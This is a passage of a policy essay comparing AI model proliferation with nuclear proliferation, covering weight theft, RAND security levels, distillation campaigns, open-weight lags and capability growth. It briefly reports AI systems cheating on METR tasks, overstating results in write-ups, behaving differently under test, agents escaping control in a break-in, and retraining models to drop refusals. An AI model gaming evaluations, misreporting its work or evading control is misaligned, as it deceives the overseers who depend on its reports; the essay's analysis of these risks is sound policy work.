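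The scarce material in AI is computing power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare advanced chips with uranium and want governments to know where the chips are. The comparison holds for small groups, because a lack of chips limits the harm they can do with a stolen model. A gang with one server can run only a few copies at once, whereas OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The comparison fails for a large state, which already has data centres full of chips and could use a stolen model the same day. Washington had a decade to notice Pakistan's nuclear program and decide what to do, even if it then decided to do little. The owner of an AI model may not find out that its weights were stolen until the thief has used them.

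Stolen weights become outdated as better models appear, whereas centrifuge designs stay useful for decades. A thief also can't learn from the weights alone how to train the next model. However, that knowledge is harder to protect than the weights. According to a later RAND report, a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but training methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and can leak in a conversation.

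### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of weight security now mostly use the vocabulary of RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people from the leading AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to seizing the building by force, and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It then defined five security levels, each by the class of attacker it should be able to stop.

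| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level cyber organisations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations in their top-priority operations |

RAND's feasibility scores apply to a single operation, so they understate the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. The experts disagreed much more about what the strongest attackers can do than about what weaker ones can do, but they broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk.

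No leading developer appears to have claimed SL4 or SL5 in 2026. Anthropic, which has described its position in the most detail, calls its standard ASL-3, which is on a different scale from RAND's SL3. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August risk report says the standard covers attacks by cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It doesn't cover attacks by sophisticated insiders or by states that use newly discovered software flaws, and Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently keep those attackers out. Fuchs was an insider working for a foreign intelligence service, so the standard would not have covered him.

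Outside estimates are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written in mid-2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, placed most of them between SL2 and SL3, with perhaps some SL4 measures at the most advanced companies. Both are informed judgements, since no company publishes enough for anyone to check them. Anthropic's report lists ten security controls and says that some have weaknesses, but the public version hides the caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

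The companies know this is not enough. Anthropic's 2026 safety policy, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recommends SL4 for the industry, and a group of specialists has published a first *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of its listed important security improvements by July 2027. By October 2026 it had built prototype environments to find out how much extreme security would slow its researchers. But that May it had doubted it could move to isolated networks within one or two years, and it thinks powerful AI may exist by then.

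Attackers are improving too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites an estimate that the time between discovering a software flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. Anthropic also expects weight theft to become more attractive as companies block easier ways to get at a model's abilities.

Much less is known about developers in allied states. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Naver, Canada's Cohere and G42 of the United Arab Emirates among 12 developers that have published safety policies, but the list doesn't show how well they protect their weights. No public assessment appears to place any of them, or Mistral, on RAND's scale. Their security is unlikely to be better than that of companies with far more money and more experience of being attacked. But smaller companies have fewer employees to vet and fewer data centres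 to guard, so their security could be better than their budgets suggest.

### What thieves have taken so far

Model weights have leaked in two well-known cases. In March 2023 someone put the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, which Meta had meant to share only with approved researchers. Meta could not get them back, and that July it published the next version openly. In January 2024 a Mistral model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4 appeared online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of one of its early customers. RAND counts at least one of the two as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

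Mistral was a friendly entrant, but its file leaked through a customer. Even perfect vetting of Mistral's own staff would not have prevented the leak.

Other thieves have taken secrets about how companies build AI. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies. Like Khan, he took documents home from work.

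Anthropic had three lapses in the spring of 2026. In March a misconfigured website revealed its Mythos Preview model before the planned announcement, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. Closing the account ended the problem because the contractors could put questions to the models but did not get the weights. If they had stolen the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access.

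Nobody has publicly reported that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, but this is only weak evidence that it has not happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. If each successful theft had a one-in-five chance of coming to light, three thefts would all stay secret about half the time. The one-in-five figure is a guess, but one or two thefts could stay secret even if the chance of exposure were quite high. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident. A duty to report such incidents would cover only the thefts that companies notice.

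### Is every friendly entrant an extra target?

It seems obvious that more owners mean more chances for a thief. Both of the older nuclear thefts fit the idea, because the secrets leaked through a partner. Khan took German designs from the Dutch, and Fuchs took American secrets after passing British vetting. West Germany could not make its centrifuge designs any safer than they were in Almelo. (Hall was American, so the United States could not put all the blame on its ally.)

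How much an additional owner adds depends on how secure the others are. Suppose several owners have models of equal value, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the chance that a thief robs each of them over a decade. If the thefts are independent, an entrant with a chance s raises the probability of at least one theft by

s × (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

A new owner's poor security matters only if nobody has stolen a program from the existing owners. Suppose there are three existing owners, each with a 50 percent chance of theft, as in the earlier example. The chance that at least one is robbed is 87.5 percent, and a fourth owner with the same security adds only 6 points. If the first three improve their security and cut their chances to 5 percent each, adding a fourth owner with a 50 percent chance raises the total from 14 to 57 percent. A friendly newcomer's poor security therefore adds little risk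 today, when the leading companies say they can't keep out the strongest states, but it would undo most of the benefit if those companies later learned how.

Thefts from different owners are unlikely to be independent. A flaw in software that all the owners use would let a thief steal from all of them, so an additional owner adds less risk. A thief who can mount only one serious operation will choose the easiest target. In that case the overall risk is that of the least secure owner, and a newcomer with better security than the existing owners adds no risk.

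The calculation also assumes that every owner has something worth stealing. A thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best one it could already run. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most of the known frontier Chinese models are open-weight. According to ai.rud.is, one of them, GLM 5.3, is as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, though the best open models generally trail the leading American ones by some months. Nobody needs to steal Mistral's Large 4 either. If South Korea's program only matches the leading Chinese open models, Beijing will have little reason to steal its model, and terrorists will be able to download something about as good.

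An entrant can have secrets worth stealing before it reaches the frontier. Companies keep internal versions of their models for testing, with the safeguards removed or with extra training in hacking or biology, and these may be more dangerous than anything they publish. A model can also be ordinary overall but unusually good at one harmful task, as Large 4's cybersecurity score suggests, and a thief might want it for that task alone.

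The entrant's own model may not be the most valuable one in the country. If an American company runs its best model in a data centre in Seoul or Paris, servers there hold a complete copy of the weights, whether or not the host state trains a model of its own. Anthropic already says that spreading its computing across providers with uneven security is a growing danger. Letting an ally host an American frontier model, to persuade it not to build one, could therefore give thieves a better target than the ally's own program would.

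## What does a friendly owner's commerce pass on to others?

Ordinary trade, as well as theft, can carry a friendly state's technology to people the state never chose to trust. India got much of its start in nuclear technology through such trade. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a plan to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. Over the next two decades the United States trained more than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers. Canada gave India a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water needed to run it. The plutonium in India's 1974 nuclear explosion came from that reactor.

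The countries that sold nuclear equipment responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on lists of items to export only under inspection. Civil trade had spread know-how and material, but not the weapon itself. As far as anyone knows, no government has ever sold a finished warhead, and reactor companies had no reason to, because their customers wanted electricity. The suppliers also kept some influence after the sale, because a reactor needs fuel. After the 1974 test, the United States stopped supplying fuel to India's power station at Tarapur, though France took over as supplier in the early 1980s.

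An AI company sells the strategic technology itself. The model that answers a question about a late parcel may be the same one that can find flaws in a bank's software. Most of the cost of a new model also comes before the first sale. If training costs F and each customer pays m more per year than the computing they use, the number of customers needed to recover the money in a year is

F / m.

If F is $1 billion and m is $100 (both invented figures), the developer needs 10 million customers. It has little more than a year to find them, because by then its rivals will have better models. A developer that sold only to governments it trusted would need those few governments to cover the whole cost.

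### Paid access

A paying customer sends requests through an app or an API, which lets other software send them. Because the model's weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can keep records and close accounts, as Anthropic did when contractors got into Mythos Preview.

These powers are much less useful if the developer doesn't know who its customers are. American companies tightened their controls after DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, distilled their models. But a congressional investigation described by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, found that Chinese users and firms kept access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad.

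The US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI describe this trade in a joint advisory from September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. Chinese companies get around developers' regional limits by using a grey market of "transfer stations" that forward their requests. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of programmers. Some requests go through aggregators, which sell access to many developers' models and automatically obscure who the user is.

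Mistral, or any Korean company selling access to a model, would have the same problem. A customer in Paris with a valid credit card could be a bakery using the model itself or a reseller passing access on to others.

### Distillation

Suppose a company wants its own model to write software as well as a stronger one does. It collects a large number of programming problems, sends them to the stronger model and stores the answers. Then it trains its own model to produce the same answers. Write xᵢ for a problem, yᵢ for the stronger model's answer, and q for the probability that the weaker model assigns to that answer. Training adjusts the weaker model's weights to make this sum as large as possible:

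Σ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The expression doesn't include the stronger model's weights. Ordinary paid access is enough because the company needs only the model's answers, which the developer sells. These answers are often better training material than text from the internet because the buyer chooses the tasks and can ask the model to show its working. The agencies report that Chinese companies also extracted the models' step-by-step reasoning.

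A distiller is hard to tell from a good customer. In February 2026 Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese labs and its Claude models, spread over 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce in a few weeks. Distillation may not be expensive either. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens of output at $15 per million tokens, which is a guess, all 16 million would have cost about $480,000.

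The advisory names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accuse them of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of how these companies develop AI. When a developer blocks one route, the companies' software switches to another. MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot in July of targeting Anthropic's Fable model.

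Some of the advisory's details conflict. It says DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to help train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. Every Claude model on the list is also newer than the first version of R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and got the end date wrong. The main accusation doesn't depend on these details, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each reported distillation attacks months earlier.

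How much a distiller gains is less clear. Kratsios wrote in April that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A company still needs chips, engineers and a fairly good model of its own to start from. Kratsios also warned that distillation lets the copier leave out security protections. The copier chooses which answers to train on, so it can discard the refusals.

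The agencies advise developers to look for unusual patterns, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and to share their findings with one another. They also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. This would also give worse answers to honest customers who look suspicious, and the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such tampering. A new developer that badly needs customers will find these measures harder than Anthropic does, although few people will bother to distil its model while a better one is available.

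No American developer wanted to help its Chinese competitors, and selling to the public was enough to do so.

### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them without stealing them. In the earlier formula, this raises s, the chance that a hostile party obtains a copy, to 1. If the other numbers in the AI example stay the same, expected harm is 29 under a hostile owner and 20.9 under a friendly one. Friendliness then reduces expected harm by 28 percent, rather than the 34 percent in the original example.

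How dangerous this is depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones, whose weights stay private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 against 368 for the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had matched K3.1 Pro's score 93 days before. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

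Distillation may explain some of this closeness. Raschka dates the release of Claude Fable 5 to early June 2026, and *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the open models of July. The agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. If they are right, some of a closed American model's abilities passed into a freely available Chinese one in less than two months, whereas Pakistan needed about a decade to turn Khan's blueprints into a bomb.

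For hacking, the lag seems to be longer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put recent open models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The figure in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is for GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.AI. These measurements count from the day a closed model went on sale, so open models are further behind what developers have in private.

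AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. During those months, people with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers can download an equally good model. Attackers also benefit from falling prices. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, and it estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

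Many developers in friendly states publish weights. Lambert's timeline includes Meta, OpenAI and, from September 2023 onwards, Mistral. South Korea's LG and Upstage, Canada's Cohere and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute have also published models. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

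None of them can take a model back, whereas Washington could at least stop sending fuel to Tarapur. The developer's monitoring, filters and bans work only on its own servers, and anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. AISI hardly needed to retrain DeepSeek's model, which refused only a few tasks and usually complied after several attempts. Asking people to delete their copies would not help much either. If 1,000 people had downloaded a model and each had a 99 percent chance of deleting it on request, the chance that every copy disappeared would be 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about one in 23,000.

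### Chinese models in American companies

Open weights have moved from China to the United States on a large scale. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month joint investigation. They found that American businesses of all sizes are adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American systems. They also found that no American open model competes at the same price and performance.

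Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so a government that tracked payments would see almost none of this trade.

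A Chinese model can be hard to notice even in the finished product. *House investigating Airbnb over Chinese AI models* (2026) recounts how an independent developer discovered that the company behind Cursor, a popular programming tool, had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's technology. The chairs compare this to the spread of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company. Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove that equipment. Inspectors can find a radio on a mast, but a model is harder to trace because a company can rename it and build it into a product that another company then builds into its own. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system.

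The chairs mainly fear that Chinese developers, under pressure from Beijing, could shape how the models behave, or make customers dependent and then change the terms. These risks depend on the owner, and an open model from France or South Korea would reduce them. Running the Chinese models on American servers, as Airbnb does, greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China but does not remove whatever the developer trained into the weights.

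The same investigation describes a harm that depends much less on who owns the model. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Public reports cited by the chairs say the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attack as described didn't require DeepSeek's cooperation, and an attacker who downloads a model from the French company Mistral doesn't need that company's cooperation either.

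Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairs' main proposals are an American program to develop open models, a list of the AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. An American open model would give companies a supplier that the US government trusts, but criminals could download it too.

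### A cautious developer from a rival state

Moonshot tried to limit this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Before publishing the weights, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data and reinforcement learning tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the company's own test of how often a model can exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent, so the cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed.

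Moonshot's stated aim, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), was to avoid publishing weights that would raise the absolute limit of cyber capabilities. By Moonshot's own figures, it succeeded, because the released version of K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent. The version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts scored above V4.1-Flash.

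The model is still very capable at hacking. The previous Kimi, K3, solved only 33.3 percent of the tasks, so other improvements added far more skill than the cuts removed. Someone with the weights and suitable data could also train some of the missing skill back in. Moonshot may have made the cuts for reasons other than caution. The week before, China had proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to create malware, and the White House was accusing Moonshot of using banned chips.

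Whatever its reasons, Moonshot deliberately gave up some performance to limit misuse by strangers. It is based in the state Washington worries about most, and American agencies accuse it of copying American models. Mistral is based in an allied country, yet its chief executive has said it will not slow down, and its new open model does best in a test of cybersecurity skill. This compares only one decision by each company, and Mistral may be more careful in ways it has not described. But knowing which government is friendlier would not have helped predict which company would cut its model's hacking skills.

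### How much does one more friendly publisher add?

As with theft, a new model helps a criminal only if it is better than what is already available. If the best existing open model has a capability b and a newcomer publishes one with a capability a, the criminal gains

max(0, a − b).

Mistral's Large 4 gives others no gain in general capability, and neither would a Korean model that only matched the leading Chinese ones. This is a strong objection to treating each new friendly publisher as a new source of danger, and it is mostly right for the models available now.

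However, a and b must describe the skill the criminal needs, and an otherwise ordinary model may excel at that skill. A friendly publisher should therefore compare its model with existing open ones on each dangerous skill separately, as Moonshot did for hacking.

An extra publisher can also shorten the lag. Raschka found that several major open models had been roughly two to six months behind at launch. Suppose each publisher's lag is equally likely to be anywhere in that range and is independent of the others. The expected lag of the closest of n publishers is then

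2 + 4/(n + 1) months.

A second publisher shortens it by about 20 days, from 4 months to 3.3. A fifth shortens it by only about 4 days. A newcomer that is usually behind the others would shorten it by even less.

These numbers are small only while the Chinese companies keep publishing their models. The House chairs note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, existing downloads would remain, but the most capable new ones would come from Amazon or another developer in a friendly state. A French model 120 days behind the frontier would add almost nothing while Moonshot was 93 days behind, but it would cut the lag by 57 days if the best alternative were Ergo. Governments that want to slow the spread of dangerous models would then need to persuade friendly states to help.

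### Is the nuclear comparison misleading?

Defenders of open models object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. They argue that most people use AI for ordinary work, so a country that treats every new model like a new arsenal will deprive its own citizens of a useful technology. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says neither could have rented such a model from a large American company.

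AISI warns about the risks of open models but also describes their benefits. A hospital or ministry can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, and no supplier or foreign government can withdraw it. Researchers can examine the weights, which helps some kinds of safety work. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject non-proliferation as a model for AI policy. They think it would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies, and they would rather strengthen the defences of systems that people might attack.

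The Hugging Face break-in gave defenders of openness a good example. When the American company OpenAI lost control of its agents, Hugging Face used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI calls that overstated. He thinks developers should not publish dangerous capabilities, because criminals can change their tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

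Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, but his answer doesn't address the other benefits. The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology is strongest against step 4, the claim that accepting friendly AI entrants is riskier than the nuclear record suggests. A government may reasonably accept more risk from a technology that helps farmers and programmers than from one that only destroys cities. The objection is much weaker against step 3, which concerns only the share of the risk that an owner's friendliness removes. General usefulness makes that share smaller, because it is why developers sell so widely.

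AI is also harder to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because a model's useful and dangerous skills are in the same weights. Suppliers could sell India a power station and refuse to sell it an enrichment plant, since electricity and bomb material come from different equipment, or at least different stages of the process. Moonshot tried to separate the model's useful and dangerous skills with its cuts, but the released model still solved four-fifths of the hacking tasks.

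An open model behind the frontier of open models, such as Large 4, can though help people who want a supplier they trust while giving attackers little that they lack. A bank or ministry that distrusts Beijing may choose a French model even if it is somewhat worse than a Chinese one, while a criminal will use the stronger model wherever it comes from. A model ahead of every other open one would give attackers something new, however friendly its publisher was.

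## What is being accepted if capability keeps growing?

Mistral's Large 4 adds little to what attackers can already do, because stronger open models exist. But a government that accepts Mistral also accepts the models Mistral trains next, and nobody knows how capable those will be. Governments that accepted a friendly country's nuclear weapons had a better idea of what they were accepting.

A nuclear test is hard to hide because seismometers around the world detect the shock, so testing was a convenient threshold for the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state. Israel is an awkward case because it has never openly tested. The threshold still mattered there, since the bargain that historians think Nixon and Meir struck required Israel not to test openly.

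The damage a bomb can do is also fairly predictable. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of harm grows roughly with the cube root of the energy released, so the area destroyed follows the rule

area ∝ energy^(2/3).

The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT and destroyed about 13 square kilometres. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb 1,000 times as powerful. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy, so such a bomb would destroy about 100 times the area, or 1,300 square kilometres, more than all the land in New York City. A bigger bomb has little military use, because the extra blast falls on suburbs and fields. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb more than three times as powerful as the American one, but it never became a regular weapon. Within a decade of Hiroshima, governments knew roughly the worst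 that one warhead could do to one city, and that limit has hardly changed since.

### Arsenals that stayed small but still grew

The friendly arsenals have stayed small. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Israel had about 90 warheads in January 2026 and that the number was stable. That averages fewer than two a year over the 57 years since Nixon met Meir. India had about 190 warheads, France about 290, and Pakistan about 170. Russia and the United States own 83 percent of the world's usable warheads.

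But the arsenals Washington accepted kept growing in power or number. Britain and France began with fission bombs and later built hydrogen bombs, Britain in 1957 and France in 1968. When Bush and Singh made their deal in 2005, outside estimates put India's arsenal at perhaps 40 or 50 warheads. That number has roughly quadrupled since, doubling about every ten years.

India's missiles have improved more than its warhead count suggests. India recently fielded the Agni-V, which can reach Beijing and may carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. It long kept its warheads in storage, apart from the missiles, but Kristensen and Korda think it may now have put a few on a submarine that makes occasional patrols. Britain is raising the limit on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260 and no longer publishes how many it has. French plans will also require more warheads. Israel stepped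 up construction near its Dimona reactor in 2025 without disclosing what the work was for.

Accepting a nuclear program has always meant accepting some growth. But that growth took decades, and outsiders could follow much of it because missiles need test flights and reactors are visible in satellite photographs. If India's arsenal doubles in ten years, the United States has several presidencies in which to respond.

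### How fast AI models are improving

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the nonprofit calculates it. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes a person time t, the fitted odds that the model succeeds are

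(h / t)^β,

where h is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even. If β is 1, the model's chance on a task four times as long as its horizon is one in five.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them much faster. METR's tasks are unusually tidy, with clear instructions and answers that software can check, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do half of all tasks that take a person two hours.

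GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, although the plausible range ran from 5 to 66. The older tasks no longer separate the best models well, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours on them unreliable.

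The difficulty of measuring capability is clearest with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June. The model cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it got 71 hours, with a range from 13 hours to more than a year of continuous work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

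The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves their ratios unchanged, so it doesn't affect the doubling time. An error that grew with task length could affect it. METR may have introduced such an error by hiring stronger people for the harder tasks, and the reanalysis could not test for that.

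However, equal proportional increases in time horizon may not mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) looked at 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are barely easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the recent gains more impressive than the early ones.

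Estimates of the doubling time vary with the period measured. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Over three years, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 35, and doubling every four months multiplies it by 512. A government that accepts an entrant's program today might reasonably plan for either of these very different increases.

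METR published new measurements on 20 November, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that gains are still exponential on tasks that can be checked, but that models are weaker at work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

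### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI systems can do AI research, their capability may grow faster than it does today. Evidence for a speed-up is mixed. Newsroom America reported that a heavily redacted METR study in November suggested AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Earlier in the year, new Claude models had started arriving every two or three months, each clearly better than the last. Todd took this seriously in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* but thought it was too early to tell. The biggest jump, to Mythos, was a single case, and it might have come from an unusually large increase in computing power that Anthropic could not keep repeating.

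In October 2026, by contrast, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one that human researchers had devised and the models had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew about the method.

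The official assessments of Sol agree with Epoch. METR concluded that the model does not make fully automated AI research possible, according to R&D World. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, but High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk.

A doubled pace and a failure to invent are compatible. Suppose AI takes over a share a of the work of research and does that share k times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

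1 / ((1 − a) + a/k).

If AI does 55 percent of the work (a = 0.55) ten times as fast as people (k = 10), the work as a whole goes about twice as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 2.2 times, because people would still be doing the other 45 percent. To go ten times as fast overall, AI would have to do at least 90 percent of the work, including choosing what to try, which is where current models are weakest. Experiments also take time to run on the chips, whether people or AI design them.

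Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI systems carrying out AI research and development entirely by themselves. They imagine 10,000 copies of one excellent AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if these copies sped up research only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. No company has reached this point, but Anthropic and OpenAI both say they are trying to automate AI research.

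### Why a judgement about one model expires

Judgements about AI capability can go out of date quickly. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year. Her middle guess was 24 hours and her low one about 15. By early March the measured figure was already 12 hours, with ten months to go, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her forecasts for software engineering felt much too conservative. She now works at METR and follows these measurements as part of her job, so a foreign ministry deciding whether to accept an ally's program would have trouble forecasting better than she did.

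Specific dangerous skills can improve faster than overall capability, as hacking did between Moonshot's Kimi K3 and its successor, despite Moonshot's cuts. A review that cleared K3 in July would have been no guide to the successor released in October.

A model is a product of a continuing program. After a government has approved a model, the developer still has the chips, the data, the staff and whatever it learned from the last training run. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year (an invented rate), the 10,000 GPUs that South Korea plans to buy for its 2027 program will do in 2030 what would have taken 80,000 in 2027, and an inspector who counts the chips will see no change. In a nuclear program, the amount of plutonium or enriched uranium limits the number of bombs, and better engineering can stretch it only so far.

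Even the judgement about the present model may be unreliable. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that frontier systems can often recognise a test and sometimes behave differently when they do. Sol's three very different horizons came from one model on one set of tasks.

This growth affects the argument in premises in a particular way. Suppose that as capability rises, owner-dependent risk D and owner-independent risk I both grow by the same factor, g. The share of the risk that friendliness removes, fD / (D + I), doesn't change, because g cancels out. The amount left over is

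g × ((1 − f)D + I).

In the earlier example, 55 parts of AI risk remained under a friendly owner. If the system becomes twice as dangerous, 110 parts remain, which is more than the 100 that the original system posed in the hands of an enemy. Growth strongly supports step 4, because it can cancel the entire reduction in risk from having a friendly owner. It adds little support for step 3, the claim about shares, unless the danger from loss of control grows faster than the danger from misuse.

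### Could a friend outgrow its patron?

Nuclear weapons have never let an ally dominate the United States. France can destroy American cities in theory, but the United States could destroy France in return, and both know it. Some fear that a large enough lead in AI would end this balance and let a friendly state impose its will on the great power that had accepted its program.

The argument starts with recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. Suppose two developers both double their capability every four months and one is three months ahead. The leader is then about 1.7 times as capable, and stays so while both keep that pace. Now suppose the leader automates its research and starts doubling every month. Six months later it is about 38 times as capable as the follower. Nobody can measure capability on such a scale, and real growth would not be this regular, but a lead can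 clearly stay harmless for years and then become enormous within months.

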